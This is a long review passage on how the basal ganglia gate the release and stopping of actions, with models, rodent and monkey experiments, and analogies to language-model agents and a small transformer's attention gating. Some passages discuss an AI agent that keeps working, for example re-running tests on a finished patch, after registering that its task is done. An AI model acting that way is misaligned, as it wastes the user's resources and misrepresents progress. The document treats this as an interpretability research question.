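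Two output nuclei, the internal globus pallidus and part of the substantia nigra, control whether the command takes effect. Their neurons fire constantly, at around 60 spikes per second in primates, and inhibit the brainstem and the thalamus, which relays signals back to the cortex. This continuous inhibition, called tonic inhibition, blocks commands without any trigger.

The main input nucleus, the striatum, can lift the block. Its neurons are silent most of the time and fire only when many inputs arrive together, which filters out weak commands. When they do fire, the release of an action takes four steps:

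1. The cortex or another command system excites a group of striatal neurons.
2. These neurons inhibit a matching group in the output nuclei.
3. The output neurons fall silent and stop inhibiting their targets in the thalamus and brainstem.
4. The command, which was there all along, now reaches the motor system.

Chevalier and Deniau made the case for this mechanism, disinhibition, in a 1990 review of how the striatum affects behaviour.

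Disinhibition allows a movement but does not specify its details. Redgrave and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers silenced the substantia nigra of rats with a drug. The rats then turned towards anything that touched their whiskers and tried to bite it, and they did not get used to repeated touches. They had lost only the ability to hold the response back. A touch was still needed to trigger it, and they still coordinated head and mouth without difficulty. The silenced nucleus could no longer send timed signals, so the details of the movement must have come from elsewhere.

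### The direct, indirect and hyperdirect pathways

The four steps describe only one of three routes through the circuit.

| Pathway | Route | Effect on the output nuclei | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Cortex → striatum → output nuclei | Inhibits them | Releases it |
| Indirect | Cortex → striatum → external globus pallidus → subthalamic nucleus → output nuclei | Excites them | Holds it back |
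| Hyperdirect | Cortex → subthalamic nucleus → output nuclei | Excites them quickly and broadly | Holds it back |

The indirect pathway also works by disinhibition, but it suppresses the action. Its striatal neurons inhibit the external globus pallidus, which normally restrains the subthalamic nucleus. The subthalamic nucleus then becomes more active and excites the output nuclei more strongly, which strengthens their block on movement.

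Albin, Young and Penney proposed the division into direct and indirect pathways in 1989 to explain movement disorders. Their account depends on dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain supply to the striatum. Dopamine makes neurons of the direct pathway, which mostly have D1 receptors, respond more strongly to their inputs, and makes neurons of the indirect pathway, which mostly have D2 receptors, respond less. More dopamine therefore reduces the activity of the output nuclei through both pathways, which makes actions easier to release. In Parkinson's disease the dopamine neurons die, so the output nuclei inhibit too much.

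Dopamine acts on two timescales. *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes a steady background level from bursts of about 100 milliseconds that follow important events. The background level affects how easily the basal ganglia release any action, while the bursts seem to matter for learning.

The direct and indirect pathways are less separate than the table shows. In monkeys, more than 80% of striatal neurons project to targets in both, according to Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*. They built this overlap into a detailed simulation and fitted it to recordings of the basal ganglia at rest. The simulated circuit selected actions even though nothing in the fitting favoured selection. When they disrupted parts of the circuit, they found that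 selection depended heavily on combining focused inhibition from the striatum with broad excitation from the subthalamic nucleus.

In a 1996 review, Mink proposed that the basal ganglia release one movement and suppress its competitors at the same time. The subthalamic nucleus broadly excites the output nuclei, which increases the inhibition of many actions, and the striatum then inhibits only the output neurons for the chosen action. When someone reaches for a cup, the broad signal would suppress other uses of the arm while the focused signal frees the reach. Redgrave and colleagues cite evidence that the broad signal arrives first. If so, the circuit would briefly interrupt any ongoing action before releasing a new one.

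### Why a brain might need a central switch

A hungry, thirsty animal that hears a predator cannot use its body to eat, drink and flee at the same time. Redgrave and colleagues call this a selection problem, which arises whenever several systems compete for a limited resource. They argue that the basal ganglia evolved to solve it.

Part of their argument is that a central switch needs fewer connections. If each of n competing systems inhibited all the others directly, the brain would need n(n − 1) connections. With a central switch, each system needs only one connection to the switch and one back, or 2n in total. For 100 systems, that is 9,900 connections compared with 200. Adding one more system would take 200 new connections without the switch and two with it. A separate switch can also change without disturbing the systems that control movement.

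They say a good switch should choose the competitor with the greatest salience, a single measure of how strongly the animal's needs and surroundings support an action. It should switch decisively even when the lead is small, and the losers should not interfere with the winner's movement. It also needs some persistence. Otherwise an animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty would take one bite, become slightly less hungry, turn to the water, take one sip and turn back.

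For salience to work as a common currency, the brain has to represent how strongly it favours an action separately from what the action is. Redgrave and colleagues discuss how the pattern of activity across a group of neurons could specify the action, while the overall intensity of firing gives its salience. In monkey motor cortex, the strength of the group's signal influenced when the animal moved rather than where.

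The known anatomy fits the list of requirements, but this doesn't show that the circuit performs selection, because the same anatomy might fit other functions too. Redgrave and colleagues also accept that much selection happens elsewhere in the brain. Later experiments have challenged parts of the account.

### The model in equations

In *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* (2001), Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned the argument into a working model. Each action has its own channel, which includes a group of neurons in every nucleus. The model treats each group as one unit. The channel's input is the salience of its action. Because the output is inhibition, a large input should produce a small output.

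Humphries (2003), in *High level modeling of tonic dopamine mechanisms in striatal neurons*, restates the model's main equations. For an action with salience s_i, the two kinds of striatal unit have the activations

D1 unit: a_i = w·s_i·(1 + λ)

D2 unit: a_i = w·s_i·(1 − λ)

where w is the strength of the connection and λ is the background level of dopamine, from 0 to 1. Each unit then converts its activation a into an output y:

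- y = 0 if a is below a threshold ε
- y = a − ε if a is between ε and ε + 1
- y = 1 if a is higher still

Striatal units have a threshold of 0.2. With w = 1 and λ = 0.2, a salience of 0.5 gives the D1 unit an activation of 0.6 and an output of 0.4, while the D2 unit has an output of 0.2. A salience of 0.15 gives the D1 unit an activation of 0.18, which is below the threshold, so it has no output and the action cannot compete.

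A negative threshold produces tonic activity. If ε is −0.2, for example, a unit with no input still has an output of 0.2. The output units have negative thresholds, so they are active by default. Each receives focused inhibition from the D1 unit in its own channel and diffuse excitation from the subthalamic units of all channels. An action counts as selected when the activity of its output unit falls to 0.05 or below.

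In *The basal ganglia viewed as an action selection device*, Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998) simulated the model with three competing actions, introduced one after another. The model selected the first, which had a salience of 0.6, and kept it selected when the second arrived at 0.5. When the third arrived at 0.8, the model switched to it, and the output units for the other two became active again. The third input had excited the subthalamic nucleus, which raised the inhibition on every channel, and only the third action had enough striatal input to overcome it.

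The modeller chooses the release threshold. Lindahl and Hellgren Kotaleski (2017), in *Untangling Basal Ganglia Network Dynamics and Function*, simulated individual neurons and counted an action as selected when its output neurons fired at less than half their average rate. When two actions competed, the model could select only the first, only the second, both, or neither.

Release can also be a matter of degree. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, used an extended version of the model to control a small robot that collected cylinders as if they were food. They calculated how far each gate was open as

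e_i = 1 − y_i / y_0

where y_i is the output for action i and y_0 is the tonic output when no action has any salience. The program limits e_i to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the action's motor command by it. In their model y_0 was 0.169, so an output of 0.169 or more blocks the command completely, an output of 0.0845 lets through half of it and an output of 0 lets through all of it.

### A simplified example with two actions

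The following formula keeps the structure of the model and drops most of its detail. The numbers are illustrative and come from no published model:

B_i = 0.5 + 0.5·(sum of saliences) − 1.5·s_i

B_i is the output inhibition on action i, and negative values count as 0. The first 0.5 is the tonic inhibition, the second term is the broad excitation from the subthalamic nucleus, and the last term is the focused inhibition from the striatum. An action goes ahead if B_i is below 0.1.

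| Tonic inhibition | Saliences | Inhibition on each action | Action that goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.0 and 0.6 | The first |
| 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.25 | 0.325 and 0.4 | Neither |
| 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.25 | 0.025 and 0.1 | The first |

In the top row, the saliences add up to 0.8, so both actions start with an inhibition of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The striatum subtracts 0.9 from the first action's inhibition and 0.3 from the second's.

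In the middle row, the circuit represents both actions but releases neither. Most of the remaining inhibition is tonic, because an action with a salience of 0.3 and no competitor would still have an inhibition of 0.2. The competitor adds the other 0.125.

The bottom row has the same two saliences but less tonic inhibition, so the first action now goes ahead. The second is exactly at the threshold and stays blocked. Measuring only the saliences would not explain why the first action was released.

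Lowering the tonic inhibition reduces B_i by 0.3 at any level of salience. In the earlier formula for an agent's stopping margin, a constant shift like this would count as a change in bias, not in the gate. But the circuit has two signals, salience, which helps to open the gate, and the motor command, which is the content that passes through it. The command has no effect on movement in the middle row and its full effect in the bottom row, so lowering the inhibition does change how much the content counts. In a language model, a completion representation could be either the content that has to reach the output or a signal that helps to release the stop action.

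Under this formula, many weak competitors can also block a much stronger action. Suppose an action with a salience of 0.6 has five competitors at 0.2 instead of one. The saliences now add up to 1.6, and the inhibition on the leading action rises from 0 to 0.4, so it stays blocked although it is three times as salient as any competitor. To counter this problem, the full model includes a loop in which the subthalamic nucleus excites the external globus pallidus, which inhibits it in return. The loop keeps the broad excitation from growing too much as more actions compete. When Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave removed that inhibition in their 1998 simulation, the model no longer released the winning actions cleanly.

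### How dopamine changes what gets through

Prescott and colleagues tested their extended model without the robot at many levels of dopamine, with two actions competing at every combination of saliences. Below 0.01, the model released neither action. From about 0.04 to 0.15, it usually released an action only partly. Clean selection of one action was most common at around 0.22, and from 0.25 upwards the model sometimes released both actions fully.

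With too little dopamine, the robot moved slowly or not at all, even when it had a target and a reason to approach it. Stronger salience partly restored movement. Prescott and colleagues compare this to people with Parkinson's disease who can suddenly move almost normally when they must escape a fire. With too much dopamine, parts of losing actions mixed into the winning one, and the robot sometimes switched rapidly between them. In all 30 trials at intermediate dopamine levels, the robot found a wall to follow and brought a cylinder back to a corner.

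These simulations illustrate how an action can be present but still fail for reasons unrelated to its content. They do not show that Parkinson's disease works this way, since the model's designers built in dopamine's opposite effects on the two pathways.

### Learning what to release

Michael Frank and colleagues used the two pathways to explain how an animal learns which actions to release. In their model, the direct pathway learns "Go" responses and the indirect pathway learns "NoGo" responses. If an action turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the inputs to its Go neurons, making the action more likely in the same situation. If it turns out worse than expected, dopamine dips, which strengthens the inputs to its NoGo neurons. Related models by Frank and others apply the same kind of gate to working memory.

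This kind of learning could itself cause continued action. If checking has often been rewarded, the animal would acquire a strong Go response for checking, which could persist even when the animal recognises that the work is done. However, as Girard and colleagues point out, learning models like this one assume that the two pathways are separate, so the overlap in monkeys is more of a problem for these models than for the idea of disinhibition.

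### How an action would end

Redgrave and colleagues give three reasons for a selection to end: the action has succeeded, it is not working, or something more important has come up. The circuit can end the selection by inhibiting the current action again or by lifting the inhibition on another.

An action can end without a stop command if its salience fades, as when eating reduces hunger. In the simplified formula, an action with no competitors has an inhibition of 0.5 − s, where s is its salience, so it ends once s falls to 0.4 and inhibition reaches 0.1. The robot's routine for picking up a cylinder ends in a similar way. While running, it boosts its own salience with a signal that switches off after the arm has lifted the cylinder.

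The subthalamic nucleus offers a faster method. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that its broad excitation of the output nuclei could cancel the current selection so that a new one can be made.

If stopping is an action in its own right, it needs its own release. Suppose continuing has a salience of 0.6 and the salience of stopping rises from zero as evidence of completion builds up. By the simplified formula, with tonic inhibition back at 0.5:

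| Salience of stopping | Inhibition on continuing | Inhibition on stopping | What goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Continuing |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | Stopping |

Continuing is no longer released once stopping reaches 0.4, but stopping is not released until it exceeds 0.7. An animal would pause between those values. A language model agent cannot pause this way because the model always produces another token, and weakening one kind of tool call may lead the agent to make another kind instead.

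A clean stop requires a signal specific to stopping, because lowering the tonic inhibition on every action can release continuing and stopping together. This happens with a tonic inhibition of 0.2 and saliences of 0.6 and 0.5, where both B values fall to zero. Prescott and colleagues' model similarly released two actions at high dopamine.

The theory also predicts that an action is harder to displace once it has started. In the extended model, releasing an action completes a loop through the thalamus and cortex that strengthens its own input. In the most extreme case, a competing action needed 176% of the current action's salience to take over. If agents had a similar mechanism, the same evidence that a task is complete would stop them more often before a round of checks than in the middle of one.

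This kind of persistence can look like a closed gate. Prescott and colleagues note that an animal may repeat an action inappropriately because the action has become more salient, its positive feedback is too strong, or competing actions fail to interrupt it. The behaviour alone does not show which cause is responsible, and their robot repeated itself at both low and high dopamine levels.

The circuit also complicates the contrast between a gate and a strong tendency to continue, because in the basal ganglia a strong competing action helps keep the gate closed. If an agent worked the same way, the tendency to continue would block the stop signal before it reached the output. In the simpler alternative, both signals would reach the output, and the stronger one would determine what the agent does. The ablation test for a gate could distinguish these cases if it removed the inhibition on stopping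 without changing the strength of the tendency to continue.

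## What animal and human experiments say about the gate

The theory that the basal ganglia release actions assumes that a brain can prepare a movement without performing it, and experiments with monkeys confirm that it can. Researchers disagree about why the prepared movement doesn't start, and one influential explanation doesn't involve anything holding it back.

### Preparing a reach without moving

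Kaufman and colleagues (2014) recorded neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys that could see a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it (task described in Lebedev, 2017, *Cortical activity in the null space*). During the wait, the neurons' activity already depended on the direction of the coming reach, yet the muscles did not respond. This is puzzling because both areas send fibres to the spinal cord. The standard explanation was that preparatory activity is a weaker version of the movement command, below the threshold for moving.

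Kaufman and colleagues proposed that the activity has the wrong pattern to move the muscles, however strong it is. For example, a muscle might respond only to the combined firing rate of two neurons, A and B. If each neuron fires 20 spikes per second at rest, the muscle contracts in proportion to any excess over a total of 40.

| State | Neuron A | Neuron B | Total | Drive to the muscle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
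| Rest | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Preparing a weak pull | 25 | 15 | 40 | 0 |
| Preparing a strong pull | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Weak pull | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| Strong pull | 30 | 30 | 60 | 20 |

Suppose a muscle responds only to the total firing rate of two neurons, A and B. During preparation, A speeds up and B slows down by the same amount, so the total stays at 40. An experimenter can read the planned strength of the movement from the difference between the two rates, but the muscle's input doesn't change. When the signal to move arrives, B rises to match A, and the total increases by that difference, which is 10 or 20 depending on the planned strength. Mathematicians call the set of patterns that leave an output unchanged its null space. Kaufman and colleagues found that most preparatory activity in monkeys lay in directions that did not drive the muscles.

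The two explanations predict different results if an experimenter strengthens the preparatory activity. If the activity is too weak to reach the threshold, strengthening it would eventually push it across. In the example, however, doubling the difference for a strong pull gives rates of 40 and 0, and the muscle still receives nothing.

No neuron in the example inhibits the command, but something must change the pattern when the signal arrives, and the null-space explanation does not identify it. That trigger would be a gate in the broad sense, since it controls when the content reaches the output. In a language model, a completion representation could also lie in a direction that has no effect on the output. Steering along that direction would fail at any strength, and researchers could search for a suppressing component that does not exist.

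Kaufman's group had earlier looked for inhibitory neurons in the motor cortex that might act as a gate. In *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution*, they conceded that such neurons might exist but be too rare or too small to record easily. Their search also covered only the cortex, so it is not evidence against a gate in the basal ganglia.

The null space may not be enough on its own to prevent movement during preparation. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* simulated a motor cortex that prepares movements as efficiently as possible. Early in preparation, its activity briefly left the null space before settling there, and the simulated hand drifted unless a further gate blocked the command. Penalizing premature movement in the model prevented this drift without a gate.

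Eye movements seem to work differently. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) recorded from a frontal area that helps monkeys follow a moving object with their eyes. Preparatory activity there predicted the later movement, which they count as evidence against the null-space explanation. They propose that the area sets a gain, a number that multiplies the signal from the moving object. Preparatory activity can then set the gain without moving the eyes, because the signal is zero while the object is still. Once the object moves, a gain of 2 doubles the response.

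### The race to stop

Researchers use the stop-signal task to study how people cancel a prepared action. Participants respond to a "go" signal, but on some trials a "stop" signal follows shortly afterwards, and they must try to withhold the response. Logan and Cowan (1984) explained the results as a race between a go process and a stop process, in which the person responds only if the go process finishes first.

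The race model lets researchers calculate how long stopping takes, even though a successful stop produces no visible response. Suppose the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the go signal and people fail to stop on 40% of trials. If the fastest 40% of their ordinary responses take less than 420 milliseconds, the stop process must finish about 420 milliseconds after the go signal. It therefore takes about 420 − 200 = 220 milliseconds.

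Schmidt and colleagues (2013) looked for this race in rats. Schmidt and Berke (2017) describe the experiment in *A Pause-then-Cancel model of Stopping*. A rat held its nose in a central port until one of two tones signaled a move left or right. On 30% of trials, a burst of noise followed, and the rat had to stay where it was to earn a sugar pellet. The researchers compared failed stops with fast ordinary responses, and successful stops with slow ones. Preparation was about equal within each pair, so any difference just after the noise probably came from stopping.

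The subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output nuclei, responded about 15 milliseconds after the noise whether or not the rat managed to stop. The substantia nigra, an output nucleus, responded at about 35 milliseconds, but mainly when the rat stopped. Schmidt and colleagues propose that both sides of the race converge on the same output neurons. Once inhibition from the striatum has begun to silence those neurons, excitation from the subthalamic nucleus can no longer make them fire, and the movement goes ahead.

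This is good evidence that the stop signal itself is gated. The noise was the same on every trial and always reached the subthalamic nucleus, but its effect downstream depended on how far the go process had progressed.

The fast signal cannot fully explain stopping, though, because it is often just one spike per neuron and the go tone evokes it too. Schmidt and Berke therefore suggest that it only pauses the movement, and that a slower signal from the globus pallidus then cancels the movement by suppressing the striatum. This slower signal begins 60 to 80 milliseconds after the noise and does not follow the go tone. In support of their proposal, movement-related activity in the striatum dropped abruptly about 150 milliseconds after the noise when the rats stopped successfully.

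Human data do not clearly show two stages. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* found that muscle activity on single trials ended before the calculated stopping time, during a brief suppression of the whole motor system. One fast mechanism could explain this. *Has stopping stopped made sense?* describes each pathway's contribution as still debated.

The subthalamic nucleus also does more than stop movement. In *The Subthalamic Nucleus Controls Action Timing under Threat*, mice ran to another compartment to avoid a punishment, and on some trials a second cue signaled them to stop about a third of the way there. Exciting the subthalamic nucleus disrupted stopping, though it should have helped if the nucleus were a simple brake. The stimulation began at the start of the trial, so it did not imitate a brief, well-timed stop signal. It may also have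 activated neurons with opposite roles. According to *Subthalamic nucleus gamma activity*, recordings in people show that one group of subthalamic neurons fires more during successful stopping and another fires more during movement.

All of these tasks use an outside signal to cancel an action the animal has not finished. An agent that has completed its task usually receives no such signal and must recognise for itself that the work is over.

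### Neurons that mark the end of a sequence

Jin and Costa (2010) trained mice to perform a sequence of actions at their own pace for a reward. As the mice learned, some neurons in the striatum and the midbrain began to fire at the start of the sequence and others at its end. This activity was specific to particular actions, and elapsed time, movement speed and the action's value did not explain it. Medical Xpress' *Every action has a beginning and an end* (2010) reports that when Jin and Costa genetically altered these circuits, the mice had trouble learning sequences.

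A neuron that fires when a routine ends resembles a completion representation. But the genetic change impaired learning of the whole sequence, not just its ending, so the experiment does not show that the neuron's firing makes the animal stop.

Geddes, Li and Jin (2018), in *Optogenetic editing reveals the hierarchical organization of learned action sequences*, came closer to testing this. Their mice had to press a left lever twice and then a right lever twice to earn a food pellet. No cue indicated whether the sequence was correct or the food was available, so the mice had to keep track of their own progress. The researchers identified 50 direct-pathway and 44 indirect-pathway neurons by making them respond to light. Among neurons with task-related activity, more than half of those in the direct pathway fired at the start or end of the sequence. During the switch from left to right, 31%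 of those in the indirect pathway fired, compared with 6% in the direct pathway.

Geddes and colleagues then destroyed one pathway or the other in trained mice. Without the direct pathway, mice had difficulty starting the sequence and performed no better than untrained animals. Without the indirect pathway, they switched levers less often. Neither loss significantly changed how often a sequence ended with the correct lever. This result does not support the idea that stop activity is necessary for ending a sequence properly, although the measure does not show whether the mice pressed too many times.

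Briefly switching neurons on had more precise effects. A half-second pulse to the direct pathway after a left press often added one more left press. Manipulating the indirect pathway removed the rest of the current pair, and the mouse then performed the next pair with normal timing and length. The indirect pathway seems able to end one step of a routine without ending the whole routine. If an agent had a similar mechanism, a signal that ended a round of testing might just move it on to the next round.

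The meaning of end-of-sequence activity is also uncertain. Desrochers (2015), in *Habit Learning by Naive Macaques is Marked by Response Sharpening*, summarises work on rodents in which striatal neurons fired at the end of a task, before the animal reached its reward. With training, this activity stopped depending on whether the animal still wanted the reward, so it seems to mark the end of the routine rather than the achievement of the goal. A probe trained on agents could similarly learn to detect the usual last step, such as a final test run, instead of a correct result.

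### Both pathways at once

Cui and colleagues (2013) found that the direct and indirect pathways both become active when a movement starts. This contradicts the simplest version of the gate, in which the direct pathway promotes movement and the indirect pathway suppresses it, so the indirect pathway should be quiet at that moment. Tecuapetla, Jin and colleagues later showed in *Complementary Contributions of Striatal Projection Pathways to Action Initiation and Execution* that a smooth start requires both pathways.

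Defenders of selection can reply, as Mink proposed, that the direct pathway releases the chosen action while the indirect pathway suppresses its competitors. If so, both pathways should be active at the same time, but in different channels. A map of the indirect pathway's connections to single output neurons would show whether it suppresses the chosen action or its competitors, but researchers have not yet made one.

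*Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* (Li and Jin, 2023) tested both accounts with a timing task. Two levers retracted from the chamber and came back after either 2 or 8 seconds. The mouse had to press the left lever after the short wait and the right lever after the long one, and only its first press counted. After 14 days of training, ten mice chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On long trials they went to the left lever first, crossed the midpoint at about 4 seconds and then waited on the right.

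Li and Jin recorded 261 neurons in the substantia nigra, and 211 of them changed their firing during the wait. Firing fell steadily in 48% of these and rose in 27%. Since these neurons inhibit movement, the first group might have been releasing the right-hand choice while the second suppressed the left. To test this, Li and Jin brought the levers back at unfamiliar times between 2 and 8 seconds. The difference in firing between the two groups tracked the probability of choosing each lever, with a correlation of 0.98.

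The neurons were probably tracking the mouse's choice rather than time, although the two changed together in this task. When the wait unexpectedly lasted 16 seconds, some mice went back to the left lever, and the neurons' activity reversed too. When Li and Jin swapped which lever was correct for each wait, the same neurons reversed their pattern even though the waiting times were unchanged.

They then changed the activity of each pathway in the striatum.

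| Change | Direct pathway | Indirect pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary inhibition | Worse choices | Better choices |
| Temporary excitation | Stronger current choice | Worse choices |
| Permanent destruction | Worse choices | Worse choices |

The direct pathway behaved as a "go" signal should. The indirect pathway behaved like a "no" signal when Li and Jin briefly inhibited or excited it. But destroying it made the mice perform worse, whereas removing a "no" signal should have helped them. That result fits the view that the pathway suppresses competing actions.

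Li and Jin propose that the indirect pathway contains two interacting circuits with opposite effects on the output nuclei. In their model, choices are best when indirect activity is at an intermediate level. If that level is somewhat below normal, a modest reduction improves choices, while a complete loss harms them. The model reproduces all six results, but Li and Jin designed it with those results in mind. Destroying neurons also gives the rest of the brain time to adapt, which brief inhibition does not.

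The recordings are also limited evidence for a gate, because the mouse was already moving from one side to the other while it waited, and the output signal closely resembled its path. Li and Jin argue that the signal did not reflect position alone, because the same neurons fired differently in correct and incorrect trials when the mouse was on the left. But the task did not isolate a choice that the mouse had made and was holding back.

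More recent work supports the "go" half of the account more than the "no" half. In *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions* (2025), researchers stimulated neurons in one part of the cortex while mice performed a sequence of eight presses. Stimulating the neurons that feed the direct pathway increased the rate of pressing, but stimulating those that feed the indirect pathway had no clear effect.

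### Selection or vigour?

A more basic objection is that the basal ganglia may not choose actions. In a 2010 review, Turner and Desmurget pointed out that animals often still select the right movement after researchers inactivate the output nuclei, although its speed or vigour changes. On this view, other parts of the brain choose and start the movement, and the basal ganglia set how vigorously the body performs it.

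The finding is hard to reconcile with a central switch. If only the output nuclei held back unwanted actions, silencing them should release several actions at once. One reply is that a trained animal with a single cue has only one strong command, so there is no other action to release. Redgrave and colleagues' example of rats that bit at anything touching their whiskers fits this reply, since the touch supplied a second command. But the reply implies that other brain areas had already done most of the selecting in the experiments where choice survived.

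Defenders can also point to the timing of the output. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Neurons Act Like Traffic Lights to Control Every Move*, researchers in Arber's laboratory found that neurons in the substantia nigra switch between higher and lower activity several times during a complex behaviour, each in its own pattern and in step with particular movements. A general control of energy would not need such specific signals. But these recordings, like Li and Jin's, show only that the output matches the action, which would also happen if the output were a copy of a decision made elsewhere.

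The vigour and gating accounts of the basal ganglia are partly compatible. In Prescott and colleagues' robot, a half-open gate gave a slower movement and a closed gate gave none. The accounts disagree over whether the basal ganglia determine which action occurs. A language model's tool call has no speed or force, so a partly open gate could appear only as a smaller margin over the alternatives.

In *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025) tested whether dopamine opens the gate for each movement. If it did, its level should rise just before a vigorous one. In mice pressing a stiff lever for water, dopamine in the part of the striatum most involved in the task instead dipped slightly as the press began. Briefly raising or lowering dopamine with light did not change the speed or size of the presses, although the same mice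 did press harder when a reward required larger presses. A steady supply of dopamine was still necessary. For this kind of movement, dopamine seems to set how readily the system can act, while something else supplies the timing.

### When release fails

Parkinson's disease is the best-known condition in which people intend actions they cannot easily perform. Liu and colleagues destroyed dopamine neurons on one side of the brain in mice. When the damage was on the side that controls the pressing limb, the mice made smaller and slower presses and earned fewer rewards. Loss of interest did not explain this, since they were as keen to drink as before and pressed much more than mice that had already drunk their fill. Levodopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's, temporarily restored large presses by raising the general level of dopamine, without bringing back its rapid fluctuations.

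These mice had a motive to act and an intact limb, and a change unrelated to the action's content restored the action. This result fits a partly closed gate and a loss of vigour equally well.

Schmidt and Berke suggest that beta activity, a brain rhythm of about 20 cycles per second, may be a sign that the gate is closed. Beta is stronger than normal in Parkinson's and weakens with treatment. In their rats, stop signals that arrived while the go tone had raised beta activity failed to stop the movement. Schmidt and Berke call the idea speculative, and the main changes in beta came too late to be part of the fast stop signal.

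*Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping* lists Parkinson's among the conditions that impair the cancelling of actions, even though a gate stuck near closed should make stopping easy. Stopping quickly requires a timed increase in inhibition, which a constantly high level does not provide.

Tics are the opposite failure, in which a person makes movements they did not intend. Caligiore, Mannella and colleagues (2017), who built a computer model of tics in Tourette syndrome, describe an experiment in which McCairn and colleagues injected the striatum of two monkeys with a drug that blocks the brain's main inhibitory chemical. The monkeys developed tics. Abnormal activity began in the basal ganglia, then appeared in the motor cortex and cerebellum at about the same time. A disturbance in the basal ganglia can therefore start an unwanted movement.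 In Caligiore and colleagues' simulation, however, a tic depended on both dopamine and cortical activity, so an open gate alone would not produce one. Either stimulating or inhibiting the motor cortex in the model reduced the number of tics.

Perseveration, or repeating an action that no longer serves a purpose, most resembles an agent that keeps testing a finished patch. As with Prescott and colleagues' robot, the repetition alone does not reveal its cause. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, let mice press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Their pressing did not slow with satiety, as it would have for food. The mice did adjust their rate when the number of presses required for each stimulation changed, so they were still responding to the result. They kept pressing because it was still rewarding,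 though an observer could mistake this for a failure to stop.

Habit is another possible cause. In a habit, the animal may know that the reward is worthless, but the action no longer depends on that knowledge, which would be weak coupling. Liu and colleagues' mice stopped making large presses when they had free access to water, whereas a habitual animal would carry on. To attribute perseveration to a gate, a researcher would need to show that the animal had registered that the action was useless, and that some event then allowed this information to stop it. None of these experiments showed both.

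### How much of the gating account survives

The evidence that disinhibition releases actions is strongest for eye movements. In monkeys, the brainstem neurons that trigger rapid eye movements fire when the substantia nigra briefly stops inhibiting them. Schmidt and Berke consider this a general mechanism for basic behaviours such as turning and walking. They are more cautious about the route through the thalamus, where the effect on the cortex may be subtler than switching activity on or off. That route matters most for deliberate, learned actions, which resemble an agent's work.

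The brain meets three of the four tests for a gate without much dispute. In these experiments, monkeys represent a coming reach during the delay, this representation is not enough to move the arm, and the release has an identifiable condition, the go signal. The disputed test is whether a separate component holds the action back. For eye movements, the substantia nigra is a convincing candidate. For reaching, the null space can explain much of the same behaviour without a separate component, and on the vigour account the basal ganglia control how strong an action is but not which action is taken.

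The evidence for a gate is weakest when it comes to ending a completed task. Neurons mark the end of a learned sequence, but none of the experiments covered here shows that an animal keeps acting after registering success because a gate blocks that information. The biology makes such a gate worth looking for in language models, though it gives researchers little reason to expect one.

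## Words and concepts held back until their place in the text

The basal ganglia may gate thoughts as well as movements. Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for the task at hand. In 2006, O'Reilly and Frank modelled it with two kinds of gate. An input gate controls whether a new item enters memory and where it goes, and an output gate controls which stored item can influence the next response. For example, someone who meets several people at once has to store each name with the right face, and later retrieve one name without the others interfering. In the model, groups of neurons at the front of the brain hold the items, and signals from the basal ganglia and thalamus open the gates.

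The output gate is the closer parallel to an agent that has registered that its task is complete but keeps working, because the information is already in memory but has no effect on the output. A transformer doesn't need a separate memory store, since attention can reach any earlier token, but it still has to select which of those tokens should influence the next one.

### A small transformer that learned to gate

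Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny transformer on a text version of a task that psychologists use to study these gates (*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*). The model reads a series of items, each with an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), one of two registers and a symbol. For each item, it must answer whether the symbol matches the one already in that register. The symbol then replaces the register's contents if the instruction is "store" and leaves them unchanged if it is "ignore".

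| Item | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | Registers 0 and 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 4 and 3 |
| 1 | Store | 0 | 5 | Different | 5 and 3 |
| 2 | Store | 1 | 3 | Same | 5 and 3 |
| 3 | Ignore | 1 | 4 | Different | 5 and 3 |
| 4 | Ignore | 0 | 5 | Same | 5 and 3 |

At the third item, the model has to compare symbol 4 with register 1 and then disregard it. Any symbol can appear in either register, so the model cannot learn which symbols belong in which register.

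The network had two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each attention layer had two heads working in parallel. In each head, every position in the text produces a key vector, which works like an address, and a value vector, which is the information that other positions can copy. A position receiving information produces a query vector. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the head copies.

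Traylor and colleagues analysed a model that answered every test question correctly. Its first layer combined each item's instruction, register and symbol at one token position. Its second layer then found the symbol most recently stored in the relevant register. The second layer gave 86.8% of its attention to items marked "store" and 0.4% to items marked "ignore".

To test what controlled this, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the information passing between chosen components. They changed one "store" to "ignore" in a copy of the sequence, then transferred only that item's second-layer keys into the original run. Attention moved away from the item in every case and the answer changed to match, so the keys worked as the input gate. In the example above, editing the first item this way would change the fourth answer from "same" to "different",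 because the model would no longer find symbol 5 in register 0.

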